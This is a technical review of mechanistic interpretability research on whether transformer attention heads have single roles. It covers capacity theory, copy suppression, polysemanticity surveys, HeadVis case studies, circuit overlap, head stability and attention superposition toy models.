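The most realistic test used a full transformer layer with frozen GPT-2 embeddings for 6,144 common tokens. The layer had to learn an arbitrary target for each token, find that target in one of 16 pairs in the context, and output the other member of the pair. Each pair occupied a single position, so attending to several positions offered no advantage. With a total key dimension of 512, models with enough heads came close to perfect accuracy, and four or eight heads usually did best. With one head and a total key dimension of 256 or more, some runs fell to almost zero accuracy and the rest reached only about 81%. The runs near zero show that a single head was also harder to train,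 so capacity may not explain the whole gap. Heads can also be too small, since splitting a total key dimension of 64 into eight heads of 8 dimensions hurt accuracy.

### Limits of the theory

The random embeddings make it possible to calculate the leakage. Adler expects real embeddings to cause more interference because they cluster, and the GPT-2 test suggests the result isn't limited to random vectors. But real embeddings also have structure that a head can use.

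The proof of the lower bound requires one set of embeddings to work for every possible list, whereas a language model trains its embeddings and heads together. Adler writes that the bound still applies to learned embeddings, but if the embeddings can depend on the list, each item's vector can contain its target's code alongside its own. One head whose dimension grows only with $\log m$ can then compare the codes, however many items share the stream. Earlier layers can also prepare vectors this way, as when a previous-token head writes the information an induction head needs.

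The theory also assumes a known list of arbitrary relations, but a rule can take much less capacity to store than a list. For example, to match each token with itself, a head can project the embeddings into 64 random dimensions, where mismatches will typically score about an eighth as much as a match. That is enough to pick out the right token, even though 50,000 tokens can't each have a separate dimension. In a trained language model, nobody knows how many relations a layer stores or how many of them follow from shared rules, so we can't use the bound to tell whether a particular head is full.

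### When wider heads win

Amsel and colleagues studied a task where splitting a head into smaller ones severely hurts performance. Given a random query point and several random candidates on a sphere, the layer must return the candidate nearest the query. A single head can do this to any accuracy if its rank equals the dimension of the points. With heads of a lower fixed rank, the number required can grow exponentially with the dimension if the answer has to be very accurate.

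Unlike in Adler's task, no candidate is a close match, so the head has to compare small differences spread over every dimension. A head that reads half the dimensions picks the nearer of two random candidates only about 75% of the time. In experiments where the task was to find the farthest 64-dimensional point instead of the nearest, one-layer models needed full-rank heads, and even 128 heads of rank 32 failed. Extra layers helped, but the low-rank models still did significantly worse.

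Language models also provide some evidence for wider heads. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models of 0.6 and 3 billion parameters with different head sizes in the layers that attend to the whole text. They kept the total dimension of the heads fixed. The table gives average scores out of 100 on RULER, a set of mostly retrieval tasks, with texts of about 4,000 to 262,000 tokens:

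| Head dimension | 0.6B | 3B | 3B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 51.8 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 58.5 |

Training loss and short-text performance barely changed. In further 0.6B models, widening only the queries and keys to 512 gave a score of 37.8, while widening only the values gave 31.3. Tokui and colleagues see this as consistent with a query-key bottleneck. The evidence is limited because the 0.6B scores varied considerably over three runs and each 3B model had only one run. Rotary encoding also used 64 dimensions of every head regardless of its size, so narrow heads had a smaller share of dimensions for content alone.

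These results don't refute Adler's. His trained heads chose among 16 items, and according to his softmax analysis, a head's dimension should grow with the square of the logarithm of the context length, or about twentyfold from 16 keys to 262,000. Both sets of results suggest that the best head size depends on what the heads must distinguish and how many keys compete.

### Why a head might overlap its features

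A head that keeps its features separate in a small model is weak evidence that heads in a language model do the same. Training favours separate features when the head has dimensions to spare. Franco and colleagues show in a two-feature analysis that penalising interference drives the features towards orthogonality. Overlap can be the better solution when there are too few dimensions, and Lee and colleagues saw a trained head mix its features in that situation.

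*Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) shows that a small head can perform better by mixing blocks of dimensions than by keeping them whole. Small heads were trained to imitate a target attention pattern over 64 keys, whose structure divides into such blocks. When the target concentrated attention on fewer keys, the heads with 8 or 15 dimensions spread their capacity across blocks and came closer to the target than any head built from whole blocks. With a flatter target, the 8-dimensional head kept its blocks whole and came as close to the target as the best whole-block head.

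Adler's construction shows how far reliable routing can be from clean subspaces. In a 768-dimensional stream, each head would handle 768 items with many fewer than 768 dimensions, so their codes must overlap. The block assigned to a head is also arbitrary and need not share any describable property. Such a head would fail both the single-condition and separation tests, even though each relation belongs to exactly one head. (Models may also spread a single relation over several heads, which the construction doesn't do.)

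In the three-feature example, the two-dimensional head routes at least as cleanly as a three-dimensional one on prompts where only one of the features is active. The overlap interferes with routing only when several features occur together, so a test for separate features should include prompts in which they do.

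## Does a head do one job on ordinary text?

Researchers usually study heads by writing a few hundred prompts for one kind of task, finding the heads that matter for the answer, and describing what those heads do. If a head has three unrelated jobs and every prompt involves the same one, the features behind the other two stay inactive. The attention patterns then look consistent, and swaps and ablations confirm that one job. This evidence may be sound, but it describes the head's behavior only on those prompts.

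Narrow prompts can also make a general head look specialized. In the indirect-object task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name. On repeated random tokens, it lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would predict. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that the head is doing the same job in both cases, and that it does this job across ordinary text.

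### Copy suppression

Suppose a text reads "All's fair in love and", and earlier parts of the model predict "love" again as the next word. Head 10.7 responds by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

They looked for the mechanism in the head's weights. They used each token's unembedding vector as the query input, to represent a prediction of that token, and the first MLP layer's output for each token as the key input. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a token's query scored higher with its own key than with any other. The head probably isn't just matching identical tokens through GPT-2 small's shared embedding and unembedding matrix, because the match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one. In 84.7% of cases, attending to a token made it one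 of the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

To measure how much of the head's work this explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of tokens in the context that the model most strongly predicted at the current position. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the token's own logit. They compared the result with replacing the head's whole direct effect on the logits by its average:

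$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions over OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. The share was 76.9%, so keeping only the head's copy suppression changed the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head did.

Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. The description of the head's routing therefore loses less than the description of its output, which supports treating the head as a routing unit, although the routing test is more lenient. It keeps the head's actual attention weights on the tokens that pass the filter, so it does not test whether the description predicts how strongly the head attends. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge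 that they cannot say exactly when, or how much, the head suppresses copying. A stricter test, which kept only the parts of the queries along unembedding vectors, explained less of the effect.

The average also gives more weight to places where the head matters more. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect. The 23.1% left unexplained overall could include a weak second job or reflect an imperfect description of the main one. Even so, this is much stronger evidence for a single role than a narrow task could provide, because the test covers the head's entire direct effect on the logits on ordinary text.

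Even with one role, the head depends on other heads, since it can only suppress what earlier components predict. When the researchers ablated the three main name mover heads in the indirect-object task, later heads partly compensated. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress. Ablating heads can therefore understate their importance.

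### A survey of all 144 heads

Estimating how common single-role heads are requires looking at many heads, not one well-chosen example. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic.

They trained a sparse autoencoder for each attention layer on its heads' weighted sums of values, placed end to end in one long vector. Each feature direction $d_i$ in this long vector has a slice for each head, so the lengths of the slices show which heads produce the feature. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

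$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For example, if one head's slice has length 3, another's has length 1 and the other ten are zero, the first head gets 75% of the credit.

For each head, one of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest shares and judged whether they were related.

| Judgement | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 |
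| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Several unrelated roles | 118 |

The share of polysemantic heads is 90% if only the 14 heads in the top row count as possibly monosemantic, and about 85% if the eight near misses also count. It also depends on how broad a role can be. For example, all ten features of head 5.10 respond to the context of a passage and promote related words. The researcher classed the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues note that "context head" could describe a single role.

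The method also has a bias that matters for routing, because it classifies heads by what they write and leaves the QK side unexplained. An induction head, for example, applies one rule but writes a different output for each token. In a smaller two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features for induction, such as "'board' comes next by induction", most of them from a single head. A human reader can recognise these as one family, but is more likely to miss a rule whose outputs are less obviously related. The ten features with the highest shares are also the ones most specific to a head, and they may not account for most of what it does.

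Two unrelated behaviours stood out in the autoencoder features of head 10.2: copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and continuing the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. Kissane and colleagues checked this head without using the autoencoder. They made a set of prompts for each behaviour and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 did the most harm on both sets, which confirms that it contributes to both tasks but doesn't show which tokens it matches in either.

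The researchers also used the features to distinguish two induction heads in layer 5 that had looked redundant. The features suggested that head 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat, while head 5.5 often responds to just one repeated token. To test this, they changed real examples so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's remained at 0.43.

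Some features come from more than one head. In the two-layer model, one feature is active inside questions that start with "Which" and makes a question mark more likely. Three heads each explained more than 10% of the variation in this feature, mostly by moving information from the word "Which". A single head is too small a unit for this feature, although many heads in the survey seemed too large because they combined several roles.

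### What HeadVis found in Claude

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has only 124 million parameters. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study heads over the full range of text, and presents four case studies from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

HeadVis collects examples of a head's attention from a broad dataset, including cases of strong and weak attention. It calculates summary scores for each head, such as an induction score, which is the average attention from a repeated token to the token after its earlier occurrence. It plots the principal components of the head's queries, keys and outputs to look for separate behaviours. It can also break down a single attention score by the learned features that match, and show which features the head copies.

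Induction heads were the easiest to interpret, but the usual description of them is too narrow. The classic induction circuit matches the current token to an earlier copy of it. Induction heads in the early layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku often work this way, but those in middle layers can match something more general. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", one head attends from the end of that line to the line break after "dream". The query contains a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the line, and the key contains a feature for a line break that follows the same sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would copy the next token.

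Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, family relations such as aunt and uncle, or items in the same position in two lists. In general, the head finds something that shares a feature with the current token and copies what came after it. Literal repetition is the special case where that feature is the token's identity. The rhyming head also performs ordinary induction, so a researcher who tested it only on repeated tokens would describe it correctly but incompletely. The induction score also misses fuzzy matches because it counts only exact repetitions.

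A head from earlier research on line breaks more clearly has several roles. In that research, it attended from one line break to the previous one and helped work out the line's width. On ordinary text, it also connects the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours cover most of the examples the researchers saw, and they form separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. The description "parts of one item" could cover the years and the long words but not the line breaks, and the clusters suggest that the head treats all three differently.

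This head fails the single-condition test but may still pass the separation test. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. Unlike a neuron, which writes to only one direction, a head can write to many, so later layers can distinguish its jobs. They haven't determined whether this head's jobs share directions. A stronger test would replace the head with three heads that each do one job and together reproduce its output.

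Even a clear behaviour can have limits that the examples don't reveal. When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The tokenizer splits all these years in the same way, and there was no sign of an exception in the attention patterns or the matched features.

Their third case study suggests the opposite. Earlier work had found a head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped the model classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue. In each case, the key contained features for content that the model had marked as relevant, the query contained features for being about to produce such content, and the head copied that content. The plots showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

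Luger and colleagues guess that this head is monosemantic, but they are not fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new text. Unless someone can say in advance which content the model has marked as relevant, the proposed role is hard to prove wrong. The head also shows how having one role can conflict with having separate subspaces. Features that are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream become close after the head's key weights transform them, so the head seems to treat different kinds of relevant content alike. (The researchers measure this closeness by cosine similarity, so it may depend on the basis.)

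The last head mostly connects places and people, but its attention on ordinary text was hard to explain. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one city from another country. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The country's query had a negative match with the keys of its own cities and almost no match with those of foreign cities. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

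It explained only part of what the head does. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others had no odd one out. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an ordinary "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position, and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head was responding to a feature that the token itself didn't reveal. The narrow set of prompts had isolated a real mechanism but made the head look simpler than it is.

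The case studies don't update the 90% estimate, because the researchers chose the heads as examples. They do suggest that heads in early layers are easier to interpret from tokens alone. HeadVis examines one pair of positions at a time, so it can miss rules that depend on competition between keys.

### Do different tasks use different heads?

Automated circuit discovery methods search a model for a small set of components or connections that supports a task. They seem to be a quicker way to test whether components have separate jobs. If heads are specialised, we might expect unrelated tasks to use different heads.

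In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP layer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples. They then set the outputs of one task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

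Removing a task's own circuit did little more harm than removing another task's circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method for scoring components and 5.4 points with another. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next, even within a task.

The circuits consist largely of MLP layers, so the overlap between them doesn't show that heads are general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Removing a whole MLP layer can damage almost anything the model does. Of the three shared heads, one mainly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. This is some evidence that a few heads have broad roles, though Li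 and Subramani describe it as preliminary. The test also removes whole components, so it can't detect separate subspaces for different tasks inside a shared head.

The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. With the method that gave the 0.7-point difference, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, on a scale where identical circuits score 1. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. A head's presence in a task's circuit is therefore weak evidence that it specialises in that task.

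Differences between circuits can also suggest specialisation where none exists. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, as in "A B C D … A B C", where the next token should be D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixed control, 75 in all.

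Makou and colleagues used ACDC, a method that goes through the connections between components one at a time and removes each one if replacing what it carries barely changes the model's prediction. The resulting circuits differed between token-frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because connections found for only one band generally helped with the others too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

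Repeated searches within the same band also produced different circuits that worked equally well. This is probably because several connections can carry the same information, so a small change in the examples can affect which ones the method removes. To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

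A head that appears only in the circuit for rare words doesn't necessarily have a special role for them. The results are consistent with the same copying heads handling both common and rare tokens. But Makou and colleagues compared connections between components and didn't test whether features inside a head differ between frequency bands, so their results don't show whether those heads are monosemantic.

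### Would another training run produce the same heads?

A head could have a clear role in one model and no counterpart in another with the same architecture and training data. Bali, Stanley and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) by training GPT-style models repeatedly from different random starting weights. They compared 26 configurations, training each two-, four- and eight-layer configuration 50 times and each 12-layer configuration five times.

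They took each head in one model and looked for its best match in the same layer of another, using the cosine similarity between attention patterns on the same prompts. The stability of head $i$ in model $m$ is the average best match over the other $N-1$ models:

$$S_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \ne m} \max_j \; \operatorname*{mean}_p \; \cos\!\left(A_i^m(p),\, A_j^n(p)\right)$$

Here $A_i^m(p)$ is the whole attention pattern of head $i$ on prompt $p$, written as one vector. Attention patterns don't depend on the basis inside a head, so we can compare them directly across models.

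Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models, and it remained when the researchers allowed matches from any layer. Stability also fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so results on short prompts may overstate how similar the heads are on ordinary text.

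This study provides direct evidence about heads because it uses no circuit-finding method. But high stability doesn't necessarily mean that a distinctive role has recurred. Heads in early and late layers also resembled other heads in their own layer, which makes a close match in another model easier to find, while middle-layer heads were more distinct from one another. Low stability doesn't show that a head is polysemantic either, because two models could divide the same jobs differently among their heads even if each head had only one.

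The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which fits with models reaching similar representations while dividing the work differently among their heads. However, the researchers used different similarity scores for the two, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Unstable heads also tended to matter more for predictions in later layers, although the correlations within layers were small and noisy.

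The instability depends partly on how the models are trained. Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, a version that handles weight decay differently, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all the attention-only ones. The models' predictive performance usually changed little, so two models that predict text equally well can differ in how reproducible their heads are.

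## Can one routing job be spread over several heads?

Two models can predict text equally well and still divide the routing differently among their heads, because each head only adds its output to the residual stream. Later layers receive the total. For one attention layer, that total is

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} \Big)\, x_j$$

The matrix in brackets describes everything the layer moves from position $j$ to position $i$. Training changes a head only through the head's effect on this sum, so nothing directly pushes each head toward a job that makes sense by itself.

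The simplest case is two heads with the same attention pattern. Suppose both attend to the previous token, and a single head would need the OV matrix $W$ to do the whole job. The two heads can then use any pair of matrices that add up to $W$. One might copy the token's identity and the other its part of speech, or each might copy both at half strength.

Heads with different patterns can share work too. Take one head with pattern $P$ and OV matrix $U$, and another with pattern $Q$ and OV matrix $V$. We can replace them with these two:

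| | Attention pattern | OV matrix |
|---|---|---|
| New head 1 | $\tfrac34 P + \tfrac14 Q$ | $\tfrac32 U - \tfrac12 V$ |
| New head 2 | $\tfrac14 P + \tfrac34 Q$ | $-\tfrac12 U + \tfrac32 V$ |

When we multiply this out, the terms that combine $P$ with $V$ and $Q$ with $U$ cancel, and the layer's output is unchanged. But each new head attends to both places and writes a mixture of both kinds of information. Someone who examined either head alone would find no clear role, even though the layer still does two simple jobs.

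A real layer usually can't make this swap exactly. Each head has to produce the mixed pattern from its own queries and keys, and mixing two OV matrices of rank 64 usually gives a matrix of rank 128, which doesn't fit in one head. If we could test a layer on every possible input, we might therefore work out what each head does. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that we can do this, except for finding the order of the heads, when the heads work in mutually orthogonal subspaces. The other heads contribute nothing when an input is confined to one head's subspace, so we can study that head by itself.

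But a language model trains on text, which is a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Many layers that behave differently on other inputs can do equally well on text.

### Sharing jobs and fitting in more of them

A distributed function is one routing function that several heads carry out together. Attention superposition is the special case in which a layer carries out more routing functions than it has heads by spreading them over the heads. A layer with 12 heads that spreads three functions over all of them has distributed functions but no attention superposition. If it spreads 100 functions over its heads, it has both. If each head instead carries out eight or nine of the 100 functions by itself, the heads are polysemantic but no function is distributed.

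The difference matters because we can sometimes undo the sharing. In the example above, the right combinations of the two mixed heads recover the patterns $P$ and $Q$. Recombining 12 heads cannot recover 100 unrelated patterns, because combinations of 12 patterns span at most 12 dimensions. The layer can only approximate the 100 jobs, which interfere with one another.

We can tell the two cases apart only if we know how many jobs the layer has, which depends on what we count as a job. This problem arose in the early toy models.

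### Skip-trigrams that conflict

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The researchers chose trigrams that one head can't easily combine. For example, a 0 followed later by a 1 predicts 4, while a 0 followed later by a 2 predicts 5. A head that attends to the 0 produces the same output in both cases, because its OV matrix receives only the vector for 0, so it would raise the logits of 4 and 5 together. The researchers call such trigrams "OV-incoherent".

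When the data contained more conflicting trigrams than the model had heads, the model spread each trigram over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as attention superposition, though they didn't yet know what algorithm the model used.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave an algorithm that handles a large number of these trigrams with only two heads. The predicting head always attends to the current token and raises the logit that would be correct if a 0 had appeared. The cancelling head attends to the 0 if there is one, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and writes the opposite of what the predicting head wrote. With an arbitrary strength of 10, the logits are:

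| Text | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +10 for 4 | nothing | +10 for 4 |
| 0 … 2 | +10 for 5 | nothing | +10 for 5 |
| 1, with no 0 before it | +10 for 4 | −10 for 4 | 0 |
| 2, with no 0 before it | +10 for 5 | −10 for 5 | 0 |

On this account, the model has two jobs and two heads, however many trigrams it learns. The researchers wrote that they were no longer sure "attention head superposition" was the best description. The trigrams had looked like separate jobs because the analysis treated the model as a set of skip-trigrams, which left out the competition between keys that lets the 0 switch off the cancelling.

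The predicting head uses only the current token, so it doesn't need attention. In an ordinary transformer, the direct path from the current token to the logits could make the prediction, leaving one head to do the cancelling.

The trained models were less tidy than the algorithm, dividing the trigrams between the two heads. Each head may have predicted for some trigrams and cancelled for others, which would make both heads look confusing even though the algorithm is simple.

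The original advice to be cautious about studying one head in isolation still holds. In texts where a trigram occurs, the cancelling head attends to the 0 and writes nothing. A researcher who ablated it on those texts would find no effect and might conclude that the head does nothing. It affects the output only in texts without a 0, where removing it would make the model predict 4 after every 1.

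### Two heads that narrow down a pair

Another toy model has the opposite difficulty, in that the current token is always the same but the right answer depends on two earlier tokens. Its designers called this "OV-coherent" superposition.

The input contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4, some irrelevant tokens, and a final 0. At the 0, the model has to name the pair of signal tokens, in either order. There are ten possible pairs, including repeats such as 3 and 3. A one-layer attention-only model with two heads learned to do this with perfect accuracy.

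Each head has an order of preference among the signal tokens, and attends almost entirely to the one it most prefers among those present. Head A prefers 2, then 3, then 4, then 1. Head B has the reverse tendency and prefers 1, then 4, then 3, then 2. Attending to a token therefore also tells us what is missing. If head A attends to 3, there is no 2 in the text, so head A raises the logits of every pair that contains a 3 except the pair of 2 and 3. Only the correct pair gets support from both heads:

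| Signal tokens | Head A attends to | Pairs it raises | Head B attends to | Pairs it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 13, 33, **34** | 4 | 24, **34**, 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | **12**, 22, 23, 24 | 1 | 11, **12**, 13, 14 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | **14**, 44 | 1 | 11, 12, 13, **14** |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 12, **22**, 23, 24 | 2 | **22** |

The table shows an idealised version. In the trained model, one head was noticeably messier and slightly raised some pairs that this scheme rules out.

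Neither head identifies the pair alone, so the function is distributed across both. A head's output can also depend on tokens it doesn't attend to, because its attention pattern carries information about which tokens are absent.

The claim of superposition is weaker. A critic pointed out that one head with at least four dimensions can do the whole task. It attends equally to both signal tokens, and each token adds 2 to the score of every pair that combines it with a different token and 3 to the pair that repeats it. (The attention weights of one half scale all the totals down equally, so they are left out here.) For the tokens 3 and 4, the correct pair gets 2 + 2 = 4, the pairs 33 and 44 get 3 each, and the others get at most 2. For two 3s, the pair 33 gets 6 and no other pair gets more than 4. The two heads are therefore dividing a task that one head could do, whereas superposition would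 mean fitting many tasks into few heads.

One of the designers later largely agreed. But the model also solved the task perfectly with two one-dimensional heads, each too small for the one-head solution. There the model is short of dimensions rather than heads, because it must represent four tokens in fewer dimensions than it would need to keep them orthogonal. Even when each head had enough dimensions for the whole task, training still tended to produce the shared solution, so models may spread a job over several heads without needing to.

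### Five attention functions in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic published a toy model in which the number of jobs is fixed in advance. The researchers created five attention functions, each with its own random OV matrix and a random attention pattern for every sample. They applied all five to random residual vectors, summed the results, and applied a ReLU. A second model had to reproduce this output with only two heads.

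The second model learns a single matrix of mixing weights. It uses the weights to combine the five patterns into two, and the same weights to combine the five OV matrices into two. Let $A_f$ and $W_f$ be the pattern and OV matrix of function $f$, and let $c_f$ be the two numbers that say how much of function $f$ goes into each head. Before the ReLU, the output at position $i$ is then

$$\sum_{f,\,g} (c_f \cdot c_g) \sum_j (A_f)_{ij}\, W_g\, x_j$$

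We want the terms with $f = g$. In the cross terms, the model takes information from where function $f$ attends but processes it with the OV matrix of function $g$. These cross terms vanish only if all five vectors $c_f$ are at right angles to each other, which is impossible in two dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found a similar geometry in a plot of five feature vectors sharing two dimensions, because the same dot products determine how the features interfere with each other.

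Superposition appeared when the OV matrices were sparse (mostly zeros) and tended not to when they were dense. The cross terms may explain why. When only function $f$ is active, the model still applies the other four OV matrices to the tokens $f$ attends to. This adds errors to nearly every coordinate of the output if the matrices are dense, but to only a few if they are sparse.

This is the clearest of the three toy models, because the five functions are independent and there are only two heads. However, the model receives the five attention patterns as inputs rather than computing them. Its mixing weights can also be negative, so a combined head may give a token negative attention, which the softmax never allows. The experiment therefore shows that superposition can be a good way to use two heads if the model can form the necessary patterns, but not that queries and keys can form them.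 Adler's capacity theory covers queries and keys, but assigns each relation to only one head.

### Independent features can share heads

The toy models so far have too few heads for their routing jobs. Heads might also share jobs whose features are completely separate in the residual stream. Researchers can test this with a factored sequence process, in which several hidden processes run in parallel and their outputs combine into one token.

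For example, suppose a northern and a southern town each have sunny, cloudy or rainy weather, and one of nine symbols reports the weather in both. The model receives symbol 7 but isn't told that it means "rainy in the north, sunny in the south". To predict the next symbol well, it has to track how likely each hidden state is.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a process with five such factors. Each factor has a three-dimensional hidden state, which takes two numbers to track because the third follows from the other two. Tracking the factors separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in activations fell to about 10, and the factors occupied orthogonal subspaces.

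The main models had 120 dimensions, too few to fit all 242. But models with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so a shortage of space doesn't explain why the models separated the factors. They also tended to do this early in training, even when it made their predictions slightly worse.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that the heads need not divide up by factor, even in this case, which looks ideal for one head per factor. Each factor requires a particular update, but only the heads' combined contribution has to produce it. A head may specialise in one factor, work with other heads on one factor, or contribute to several factors at once. Which happens depends on how the data is generated, the number of heads, and the course of training.

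### Why the data affects the division

The data's role is clearest in processes where old evidence loses value at a steady rate. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives the heads' behaviour from the eigenvalues of the process, which set this rate. If the relevant eigenvalue is $\lambda$, a token $\Delta$ steps back affects the current estimate in proportion to $\lambda^\Delta$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, this factor is 0.7 one step back, 0.49 two steps back and 0.343 three steps back. If $\lambda$ is negative, the influence alternates in sign as it shrinks.

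Simplex, the research group to which Shai belongs, used this reasoning to publish predictions for two factors before running the experiment:

| Eigenvalues of the two factors | Predicted number of heads | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | One pattern suits both factors |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | The influence fades at different rates |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | Attention can't be negative, so the alternating factor needs separate heads for odd and even distances |
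| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | The two factors differ only in sign at odd distances |

In the first case, a single head handles two independent factors. It can still keep them separate because its OV matrix writes each factor's update to a different subspace. The head is polysemantic if we count each factor as a role, but the two updates don't interfere with each other.

The third prediction assumes that the heads keep the two rates apart. If they share the work, two heads are enough in principle. Let their attention be proportional to $0.7^\Delta + (-0.3)^\Delta$ and $0.7^\Delta - (-0.3)^\Delta$, neither of which is ever negative:

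| Distance | Head 1 | Head 2 | Half the sum | Half of head 1 minus head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.700 | −0.300 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.370 | 0.343 | −0.027 |

Both heads write to the first factor's subspace with a strength of ½. In the second factor's subspace, head 1 writes with a strength of ½ and head 2 with −½. Each factor gets exactly the right influence, although neither head's pattern looks like either factor's. The OV matrices also have to rescale what the heads write, because the softmax makes each head's weights add up to one. A model with three heads could have one clean pattern per job, while a model with two would have to use mixtures, so the number of heads can determine whether they look interpretable.

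### Recovering the combined pattern

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit* introduces a quantity called effective subspace attention to recover the computation in such cases. It combines the attention patterns with what the heads write through their OV matrices. The study's abstract gives no formula or measurements, but the example above suggests a simple version. If $w^h_f$ is the strength with which head $h$ writes to the subspace of factor $f$, then

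$$E_f(i,j) = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, w^h_f$$

measures how much position $j$ affects factor $f$ at position $i$, whichever heads carry the information. In the example, it gives $0.7^\Delta$ for the first factor and $(-0.3)^\Delta$ for the second. Any other division of the work that produces the same updates gives the same result. Unlike an ordinary attention pattern, it can be negative.

According to the abstract, the recovered contributions match the computation that theory predicts, even when the maps of the individual heads are illegible. The factors are independent and have their own subspaces, but they can share the attention circuits that update them. Finding two orthogonal features therefore doesn't show that different heads handle them.

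This method will be harder to apply to language models, where we don't know the factors, their subspaces or the correct updates in advance. We wouldn't have to choose the right head, but we would still have to choose the right feature. If we chose the wrong subspace, the sum over heads would still produce a pattern, but it might mix several computations.

### How training affects the division

As transformers train, their heads specialise in stages, and many remain redundant. To explain this observation, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a simplified task in which the relevant information is at one position in the input. In their model, the heads are unspecialised at first, and then align with the hidden signals one after another.

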